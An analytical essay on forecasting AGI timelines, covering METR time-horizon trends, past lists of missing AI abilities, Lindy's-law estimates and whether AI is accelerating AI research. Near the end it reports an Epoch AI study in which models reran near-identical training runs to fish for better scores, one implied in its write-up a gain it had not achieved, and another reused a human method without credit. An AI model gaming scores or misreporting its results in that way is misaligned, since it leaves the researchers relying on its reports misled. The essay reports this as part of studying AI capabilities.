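METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. The agent's chance can still vary widely between tasks of about that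 length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is about a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continues, the wait for a horizon of *H* hours is

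months = 3.6 × log₂(*H* / 27)

Suppose some important endpoint needs a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours. That is 2.6 doublings away, or about 9 months. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. So a twelvefold uncertainty about the threshold adds only about 13 months of uncertainty about the date.

The calculation assumes that the trend holds, and that the endpoint needs nothing the trend fails to capture.

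The trend has a decent short-term record, which bears on the first assumption. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too low in March, after METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

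Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people have only a small effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the dates by only about four months.

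A change of pace would do more damage. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's first revision of 2026, expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, accounted for a sizeable share of computing budgets. The slower rate would double the waits:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
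|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |
| One hundred work-years (200,000 hours) | 46 months | 90 months |

Equal multiples of time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to regular, which supports the extrapolation, but tasks that take a work-year are far longer than any in the data.

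### What the trend may miss

The second assumption is harder to defend because METR chose tasks that a program or a clear rule can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use the results in training. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

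OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking training runs, but failed at three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for running models.

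Naam (2026) turns this into a general objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He converted models' scores on a broad benchmark index into METR-style horizons and compared them with the companies' own measurements. At 80 per cent reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

On an exponential trend, even a gap that large only delays the forecast if the ratio stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, no fixed delay would correct the forecast. But four months is a short record, and Naam used a conversion rather than METR's own measurements of those models. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies'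 tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

A benchmark can also hide differences between models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two leading models scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but one scored 17 points higher than the other when people graded their work.

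A future breakthrough could still put the missing abilities on the same trend. The trend already includes some breakthroughs. METR's data go back to 2019, before reasoning models existed, and time horizons have grown faster since those models arrived. The trend might therefore continue only if new ideas keep turning up at about the same rate. A forecaster who extends the line to 2028 may get the date right without knowing how many more breakthroughs, if any, it will take.

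### If nobody knows the threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection still applies because nobody knows which time horizon matters. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks suit a newcomer with little background knowledge, while experienced employees rely on years of it. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

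The usual reply is that, because growth is exponential, even a large mistake about the threshold changes the forecast date only slightly. If the threshold is wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, the date is wrong by only about three years. Even if AGI needs a horizon of a hundred work-years, the output of a large research group, instead of one work-year, that is still less than four years away at the current rate.

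This is a good reply to someone who thinks the threshold is high, but not to someone who thinks there is no threshold, because the missing ability doesn't grow with the length of task an AI can do. An AI might complete any well-specified project, however long, and still be unable to judge which projects are worth starting. In that case, advanced AI could need one more idea or five, and we couldn't tell which from the time horizon.

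METR has begun to test models on tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

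## The case that each breakthrough uncovers further obstacles

METR began testing whether AI agents could design good evaluations only after the agents could finish day-long tasks with checkable answers. While agents were failing at ten-minute tasks, nobody had much reason to ask about their judgement. On the third view of breakthroughs, a success in AI research usually removes the obstacle everyone was looking at and makes the goal seem close before people run into the next obstacle.

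If that is right, a list of known gaps gives only the minimum number of breakthroughs still needed. Khoja and Hiscott counted one missing idea when they went through the AGI score, but an AI with that idea might lack two more that no test of today's systems could reveal.

### The first-step fallacy

The oldest version of the argument comes from machine translation. In June 1952 the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, according to his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time. The early programs did little more than look words up in a dictionary, but experts could make good sense of the results, and many researchers came to feel that a working system was "just around the corner". Bar-Hillel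 called this an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed".

Suppose a task involves 100 problems, of which 90 take a month each and ten take five years each. A team that does the easy ones first will have solved 90 per cent of the problems after 90 months but done only 13 per cent of the work.

Bar-Hillel went further and tried to prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", where the box is a child's toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. A program would need such knowledge about everything, and Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, wrote that nothing like it "could conceivably stand at the disposal of computers". He thought speculation about translating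 with machines that learn was premature at best.

Bar-Hillel was right for a long time. As late as 1995, the translation researcher Macklovitch (1996) gave a paper called *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. Machine learning later solved the problem. Google researchers first tested the transformer on translation, in 2017, and the language models that developed from it have no trouble with the box and the pen. Bar-Hillel was right that a large gap remained when others thought they were nearly finished, but wrong that nobody would ever close it.

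Bar-Hillel was just as doubtful about AI in general. In 1958 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a program in *Programs with Common Sense* that would use common sense to make everyday plans. In the discussion of the paper, Bar-Hillel replied that the gap between the proposal and a working program was enormous, and that he wasn't persuaded anyone had taken even the first step across it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited him with naming the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating limited early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed. Dreyfus (2012) wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that first-step thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built in".

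Since *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus had been collecting examples from chess, problem solving and translation in which dramatic early success was followed by sudden difficulty. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, a program Simon had helped write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Two other researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus remarked that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the Moon.

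Dreyfus also asked whether AI was on a continuum, where each gain takes more effort than the last, or faced a discontinuity, "like the tree-climbing man who reaches for the moon". At a discontinuity, more effort doesn't help without a breakthrough. He thought that chess and translation both relied on kinds of human thinking that digital computers could not imitate. Yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through far more moves than earlier programs could, an approach Dreyfus had expected to fail. Translation did need a new method. By 1965 both fields had stalled after early success, so nobody could have used that pattern to tell which one needed a new idea.

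*Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), lists the first-step fallacy first among four common mistakes about AI. Her examples were people who had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much greater. Deep Blue's methods led to little outside games, and IBM sold off much of its Watson health business in 2022, but GPT-3 led directly to ChatGPT and then to models that prove theorems. Some first steps do lead to others, and knowing about the fallacy doesn't help anyone identify them in advance.

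Mitchell also explained that obstacles stay hidden because people are barely aware of the thinking that comes easily to them, such as following a conversation or making sense of a street, so they leave it out when they list what a machine has to learn. This is a form of Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make machines match adults at checkers than one-year-olds at seeing and moving. Other sceptics reject the paradox, and a January 2026 essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter calls it "neither true nor useful". Which tasks are hard for machines also changes over time. Mitchell listed translation among the tasks that had turned out relatively easy for machines, although it was once the standard example of a task that was harder than it looked.

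### A ladder without a visible top

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor (2024) describe a "ladder of generality" rather than a single step. Each rung is a more flexible way of computing than the one below. The ladder starts with special-purpose hardware, followed by programmable computers, computers that store their programs in memory, machine learning, deep learning, pretrained models, and models trained to follow instructions. Each rung reduces the work of getting a computer to do something new. For instance, machine learning let people collect examples instead of writing rules, and with an instruction-following model they can often just ask for what they want.

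Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody knows what the next rungs are, or whether the ladder comes to a dead end. Their book came out in September 2024, the same month that OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which is arguably the next rung. They were right that people on one rung can't tell what the next will be, even when it is only days away. But we can't estimate how many rungs are left by counting the six already climbed.

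In 2024 LeCun said that language models lacked four things or had them only in a primitive form: an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a scene. He thinks most of the field is taking the wrong approach. Yet he now expects AGI in "several years", according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that its author updated in October 2026.

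Narayanan has changed his emphasis too. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) maintained that AI is a "normal technology" unless and until there is some discontinuity. But in an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he said that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough. He expected people to keep the work that nobody can specify, because of "unknown unknowns".

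That is a large concession from someone who had listed half a dozen barriers to useful agents the year before. It also changes how useful such a list is, because if AI soon acquires any ability that people can describe clearly, the barriers that last will mostly be ones nobody has managed to write down.

### The whack-a-mole argument

An audience member made much the same point in 2025, at a debate between Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* continues their debate in writing. Demski gave a probability of 50 to 60 per cent that AI far beyond human ability would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a probability of less than 4 per cent that the kind of work the big AI companies were doing would lead to AGI by then.

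The audience member, Mateusz, noticed that the two kept repeating the same exchange. Benson-Tilsen would point out a flaw in language models, Demski would suggest a plausible fix, and Benson-Tilsen would point out another flaw. Mateusz compared this to debates about AI risk, in which a pessimist names a danger, an optimist offers a remedy, and the pessimist names another. After enough rounds, the optimist should expect dangers that nobody has thought of, even if every remedy so far would work. By the same reasoning, Demski should expect language models to have flaws that nobody has named, and he could not be confident about 2030 without a general theory of intelligence that covered them all.

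Demski replied that the comparison fails because AI companies can try again, while safety researchers might get only one chance with a superintelligent system. If there are 20 hidden problems and researchers have a 90 per cent chance of solving each at the first attempt, they have about a 12 per cent chance of solving all 20. If they can retry as often as they like, they will solve them all, in about 22 attempts in total on average.

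This is a good reason to think that hidden flaws won't stop AI development for ever. It is weaker support for a particular date, because retries take time. Twenty flaws that take three months each to fix would delay development by five years if each became visible only after the last was fixed. The 90 per cent figure in the example also depends on researchers already knowing roughly how to fix each flaw. Where they don't, more attempts with the old methods won't remove the flaw, and they will need another breakthrough.

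Demski also thought that companies only had to fix the flaws that stopped AI from doing AI research, and AI could then take over the work. Models might remain worse than people in many ways while progress sped up greatly. On this view, fewer breakthroughs are needed, because robots that can't fold laundry and models that misjudge physical scenes matter only if AI research depends on those abilities.

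Benson-Tilsen objected that the missing ability might be the one most necessary for research. He argued that if companies fix a hundred flaws and the systems are still not creative, they still can't do much creative science. He also didn't expect AI to help human researchers enough by taking over their routine work. He argued that most scientists never have the kind of idea that is needed, and the lucky ones have only one, so giving them ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many ideas. He doubted that automation would even double the speed of the research that leads to AGI.

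Demski thought language models were already "a little bit creative". In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model was only attaching a name to something it already had. He said a child forms the idea of a chair largely alone and learns the word afterwards.

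Part of their disagreement is now easier to judge. In 2025 both men accepted that models did badly on new problems. When Demski asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model would usually assume what it had to prove, and in later versions the mistake was only harder to spot. In 2026 AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, along with many other open problems, so that flaw did not last. But mathematicians had chosen the conjecture and stated it exactly. An August 2026 essay listed by Narayanan and Kapoor concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, where the goal is less definite. Demski's second reply depends on how long that remains true.

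### What became of earlier lists

Dated lists of what AI lacked test the view better than general impressions do, because their authors could not adjust them afterwards. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, named four conceptual breakthroughs still to come in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Mitchell began her 2021 paper with three technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. LeCun said in 2022 that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. In 2025, three items came up repeatedly: continual learning, data efficiency (learning from few examples) and reliability.

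| What was missing | Named by | State in December 2026 | What brought the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Russell, 2019 | Largely solved | Scale, then human feedback |
| Building new concepts on earlier ones | Russell, 2019 | Partly solved | Scale and reinforcement learning |
| Inventing high-level actions for planning | Russell, 2019 | Partly solved | Scale and reinforcement learning |
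| Deciding what to think about | Russell, 2019 | Partly solved | A new idea: reasoning models |
| Self-driving cars | Mitchell, 2021 | In service in some cities | Years of engineering |
| Housekeeping robots | Mitchell, 2021 | Mostly demonstrations | Engineering and larger models |
| Conversational companions | Mitchell, 2021 | Solved | Scale, then human feedback |
| Knowing that objects move with a table | LeCun, 2022 | Solved within about a year | Mostly scale |
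| Continual learning | Several people, 2025 | Unsolved | Notes and long contexts as substitutes |
| Data efficiency | Benson-Tilsen and Demski, 2025 | Unsolved | More data as a substitute |
| Reliability | Andrej Karpathy, 2025 | Better, but unsolved | Reinforcement learning and engineering |

Some of these verdicts are open to argument, especially the partial ones. Russell's third item, for example, is planning with high-level actions. People planning a trip think about booking a flight and getting to the airport, and leave the movements of their fingers until later. Earlier programs could plan this way if somebody supplied the high-level actions, but they could not invent them. Today's agents divide long projects into sensible stages, but they may have learned most of those stages from human writing. Whether that counts as a solution depends on whether AGI will have to plan things that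 nobody has written about.

Russell expected conceptual breakthroughs, but the main one for language, the transformer, had been published two years before his book. Most of the remaining progress came from scale. His fourth item, deciding what to think about, did require something new. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, and 80,000 Hours notes that they came to reconsider, backtrack and compare hypotheses without being taught to.

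The history of reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning is some evidence against the view that success mainly uncovers obstacles. Before 2023 the method didn't seem to work, because models made so many mistakes that their reasoning rarely ended in a correct answer, which left nothing to reinforce. Once scaling produced models that made fewer mistakes, a fairly simple version of the method worked very well. A forecaster who allows for hidden obstacles should also allow for old ideas that will start to work when something else improves.

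LeCun's prediction failed quickly. GPT-3.5 could answer the question about the table with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. Almost all their training text predated his remarks, so they can't simply have picked up the answer from discussions of his example. A great deal of text evidently implies such things, even if, as he assumed, none explains them. His broader worry has held up better. Khoja and Hiscott reported that in 2025 the best models still did little better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. The missing ability had narrowed from physical common sense in general to physical common sense about video.

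The 2025 items have remained obstacles for longer, although little more than a year has passed. On data efficiency, Demski pointed to a competition in which researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. The models reached about the level of GPT-2, a system from 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because people achieve far more with the same amount of language. Companies have mostly avoided the problem by producing more data. In mathematics, for example, they can have a model attempt 100,000 problems and train the next model on the correct solutions.

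Reliability is a different sort of obstacle. Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla for five years, said in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* (2025) that a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has only "the first nine". Getting to 99 per cent takes as much work again, and so does getting to 99.9. His team got through two or three nines in those five years. The later nines matter because errors accumulate. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will succeed in 61 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent, in 95 per cent.

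Reliability fits the third view well, because people don't worry about reaching the third nine (99.9% reliability) while a system still usually fails. But according to Karpathy, each nine takes more of the same kind of work, so self-driving cars could disappoint people for years even if they needed no new breakthroughs. A newly uncovered obstacle lengthens the time remaining, but it requires another breakthrough only if existing methods can't overcome it.

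### Why the lists never run out

New items did appear after each list, as the view predicts. This is partly because people list what AI can't do and leave out what it can, so they will have something to list until AI can do everything. For example, Epoch AI wrote a set of extremely hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and then an even harder tier. GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved that tier by September 2026, little more than a year after the tier was released. Epoch has moved on to 50 research problems that nobody had solved, and by September AI had solved six of them. The test always contains unsolved problems because Epoch keeps adding them. Someone who noticed only that AI still failed at some problems would miss how much harder the problems had become.

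Some new items are also the unsolved parts of old ones. Models can now build on earlier results within a single project, which covers part of Russell's second item. They don't keep what they have learned after the project ends, and people now call that missing ability continual learning. A list can therefore stay the same length while the gaps on it get smaller.

Researchers have also known about the problem of continual learning for decades. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network trained on a second task could abruptly lose what it had learned from the first. Researchers have worked on this problem, called "catastrophic forgetting", ever since, but it didn't look like the main obstacle to AGI while networks couldn't hold a conversation. Common sense was a known problem too, and McCarthy and Bar-Hillel were arguing about it in 1958. Researchers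 knew about these obstacles but couldn't tell how much they would matter or which would be solved last.

Prompt injection is a better example of an obstacle that nobody could have listed in advance. Hidden instructions work only on a system that follows instructions in ordinary language, and before about 2020 no system did this well. By 2025, Narayanan counted prompt injection among the main barriers to useful agents. If researchers build systems that keep learning on the job, those systems may well have weaknesses that today's models are too limited to show.

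So the record supports the claim that lists of missing abilities are incomplete, but not the practice of adding one breakthrough to the total for every new item. According to the table, most of the progress in language and reasoning since Russell's book came from two new ideas, training on human feedback and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Together with scale, they made a large difference to all four of his items and settled the examples about conversation and the table. But neither idea gave models lasting memory or made them learn from as few examples as a child does, and those may be the gaps that need something new.

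Accurate examples can support either answer, depending on which ones are chosen. A defender of current methods can cite the table, the pen and the Winograd schemas, which were all solved by larger models trained on more text. A critic can cite housekeeping robots, data efficiency and the self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020. 80,000 Hours uses LeCun's mistake about the table to warn anyone who bets against deep learning, and Mitchell opens with the fact that those cars had not arrived.

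Russell's list is more useful than most because he wrote it before the results were known and said each item needed a conceptual breakthrough. But he set no test for when an item would count as solved, so people can still disagree about whether three of the four have been.

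## The case that the speed of discovery matters more than the number

If four breakthroughs are missing, as Russell thought in 2019, finding them will take four years at one a year, or eighty years at one every twenty years. When AGI will arrive therefore depends on how fast breakthroughs come as well as how many are left. On the fourth view, speed is more useful to ask about, because people have some evidence about it and may be able to change it.

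### Dividing the number by the rate

Suppose that *R* breakthroughs remain and that researchers make *r* of them a year on average. Then

expected wait = *R* / *r*

If four breakthroughs are left and one arrives every four years, *r* is 0.25 and the expected wait is 16 years. An ordinary breakthrough leaves three and cuts the wait to 12 years. A breakthrough that also doubled the speed of research would cut it to six years. The doubling halves the wait whatever *R* is, so it brings AGI closer without giving anyone a better idea of how many breakthroughs are left. Forecasters could therefore be right to shorten their timelines after a breakthrough even if Yudkowsky is right that the number stays unknown.

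In the formula, though, the number of breakthroughs left matters at least as much as speed. Having twelve left instead of four would triple the wait, and so would cutting the speed of research to a third. If none is left, *r* doesn't matter, and the date depends on engineering and money. The case for concentrating on speed is practical, because the dates of past breakthroughs give some evidence about *r*, while nobody can look up *R*.

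### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used those dates in his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was answering people who say language models can never become AGI, AI needs a new paradigm (the family of methods a field builds on), and AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. He accepted the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument, and asked how soon one might arrive.

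He relied on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that what has lasted *T* years should be expected to last about *T* more. In its exact form,

chance of waiting more than *t* further years = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

This follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between the last paradigm and the next. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the next paradigm is *t* years away, that fraction is *T* / (*T* + *t*). A longer wait means a smaller fraction, so the chance of waiting more than *t* years is the chance that the fraction is below *T* / (*T* + *t*), which is *T* / (*T* + *t*).

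The transformer was nine years old in 2026. Putting *T* = 9 and *t* = 9 into the formula gives one half, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine more years. With *t* = 3 it gives 9/12, or three-quarters, which leaves a one-in-four chance that the next paradigm arrives within three years. There is also a one-in-four chance that it takes more than 27. For a paradigm as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a one-in-four chance of arrival within about five.

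He concluded that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give it a 25 per cent chance of being developed in the next three to five years, which is about as long as many people expect AGI to take with language models alone.

The three-year figure doesn't depend much on Lindy's law. If new paradigms instead arrived at random at a steady average rate, with the same median wait of nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 21 per cent. The two models differ more about long waits. With a steady rate, the chance of waiting more than 27 years is one in eight, half the chance under Lindy's law. Under Lindy's law the average wait is infinite, so it gives no value of *r* for the formula above.

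Alexander considered two reasons why the wait might be longer. One is that people find the easy ideas first. He replied that fields also gain researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. He also expected AI systems to add to the effort, so he thought Lindy's law was more likely to overestimate the wait than underestimate it. The other is that a new method takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thought companies had spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have.

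### Choosing where to start the clock

The result depends heavily on which past breakthrough the missing one resembles. Alexander's own list of discoveries gives these waits:

| Last advance of the size needed | Years since, in 2026 | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
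| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Training on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Choosing a row means judging how big the missing idea is. LeCun's view fits the transformer row, and Marcus's fits the deep-learning row or an earlier one. So people who disagree about what is missing will also disagree about how soon it will come, even if they all accept Lindy's law.

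The gaps on the list, which last 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, may overstate how much discovery has sped up, because people remember recent advances of modest size and forget old ones. For example, the list leaves out backpropagation, which would split the 43-year gap in two.

We also can't use Lindy's law to work out how far through a gap we are. Between 1967 and 2010, its median estimate of the remaining wait would have been too short for the first 21 years and too long for the next 21. The law is a reasonable way to assign a probability when we know little else, and it gives us good reason to doubt that a new paradigm must be decades away, but no reason to think that one is close.

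### If one paradigm isn't enough

Alexander's estimate is for a single new paradigm. Lindy's law can't usefully estimate the wait for the one after that, because both *T* and the median wait return to zero on the day a new paradigm arrives.

In the steady-rate model, if two breakthroughs are needed, each with a median wait of nine years, and the search for the second starts only after the first is found, the median wait for both is about 22 years. The chance of having both within three years is 2 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for one. The number of breakthroughs needed therefore has a large effect on the three-year chance, which is the figure Alexander wanted his readers to take seriously.

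Alexander also argued that the missing paradigm might cause hardly any delay. He said new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning computing power into better results. Language models still improve with scale, so the big laboratories have no reason to risk switching to another approach. If scaling stalled, he expected "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would resume.

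Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning offers some support for this. The idea already existed when scaling made it work, and companies adopted it quickly. Continual learning is evidence against it, because companies still have not solved catastrophic forgetting after decades of proposals. They may not have tested the best proposals at full scale, but nobody can be sure that any of them would work.

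The prediction of a quick recovery also weakens the estimate from Lindy's law. If laboratories didn't need a new paradigm and so haven't looked hard for one, nine years without one are poor evidence of how long a serious search would take. It might take months, as Alexander thinks, or decades.

### A breakthrough that gives little warning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks that AI needs a new paradigm, but he expects it to arrive far more abruptly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He didn't count them as AGI either, because they couldn't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

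Byrnes thinks they lack something like the brain's way of learning. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and the genome that specifies the whole brain is fairly small. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers haven't found, and guesses that finding it will "probably" take 5 to 25 years.

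His most unusual estimate is that getting from a method that seems irrelevant to AGI to full superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

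His reason is that language models learn by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but helps them less in going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did in board games. Getting it to do anything impressive would be most of the difficulty, and any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have stopped it before that point. He also expects it to need only about one gaming graphics card for training, so there would be no giant data centre to alert others to it.

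If Byrnes is right, a small group could find the last missing idea while almost everyone else was still arguing about how many ideas language models lacked. To outsiders, the group's work would look like another minor research project. Yudkowsky predicted something similar, except that in Byrnes's scenario even some of the discoverers might not realise how close they were to advanced AI.

A comment under the essay disputes the last step. The commenter points out that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to turn into today's systems. The commenter expects a new paradigm to first appear in a weak, inefficient version. Companies would run it on the data centres they already have and combine it with language models, so its effects would show up gradually. The commenter expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research this way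 more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Go programs also took many years to go from amateur to champion level, and imitating human games helped them a good deal.

The record of AI so far supports the commenter's view, since new methods have usually been useful in some weak form long before they were impressive. Byrnes can answer that most of this record comes from systems that imitate people, which he expects the next paradigm not to do. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money to be made, and gives wheeled suitcases as one of a few exceptions. Neither side has an example of a brain-like system, and they disagree about whether there would be more than a year of warning or almost none.

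### Is AI already speeding up the search?

Byrnes argued that money and effort don't guarantee a discovery, pointing out that a million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. If AI can also find the ideas that AI is missing, *r* could rise steeply, and forecasts based on the dates of human discoveries would be far too slow.

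There is good evidence that AI research as a whole has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

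However, the pace of improvement can double without the rate of breakthroughs doubling. Most efficiency gains come from many small changes, as Genewein and colleagues note, and AI seems best at small changes. Anthropic claimed in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. Suppose AGI needs six years of incremental work at the old pace, and then one breakthrough that takes nine years to find. Doubling the speed of the incremental work alone would cut the total from 15 years to 12, while doubling the speed of both would cut it to seven and a half.

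### Tests of whether AI can invent methods

In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarised a study in which Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent new training methods. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and no internet access. Each had to invent a way of improving a language model in the later stages of its training, and to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper that introduced it.

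Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have got there by copying techniques it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 implied otherwise in its write-up. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model) but barely mentioned them in its write-up.

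Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so having the idea wasn't enough. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, but say recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier.

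The human method is useful but a far smaller advance than the transformer, so a model that can't match it is unlikely to produce a new paradigm by itself. However, Epoch chose a human project that had worked, and many don't. The result would be more informative if we knew how often a skilled team with the same budget would have succeeded.

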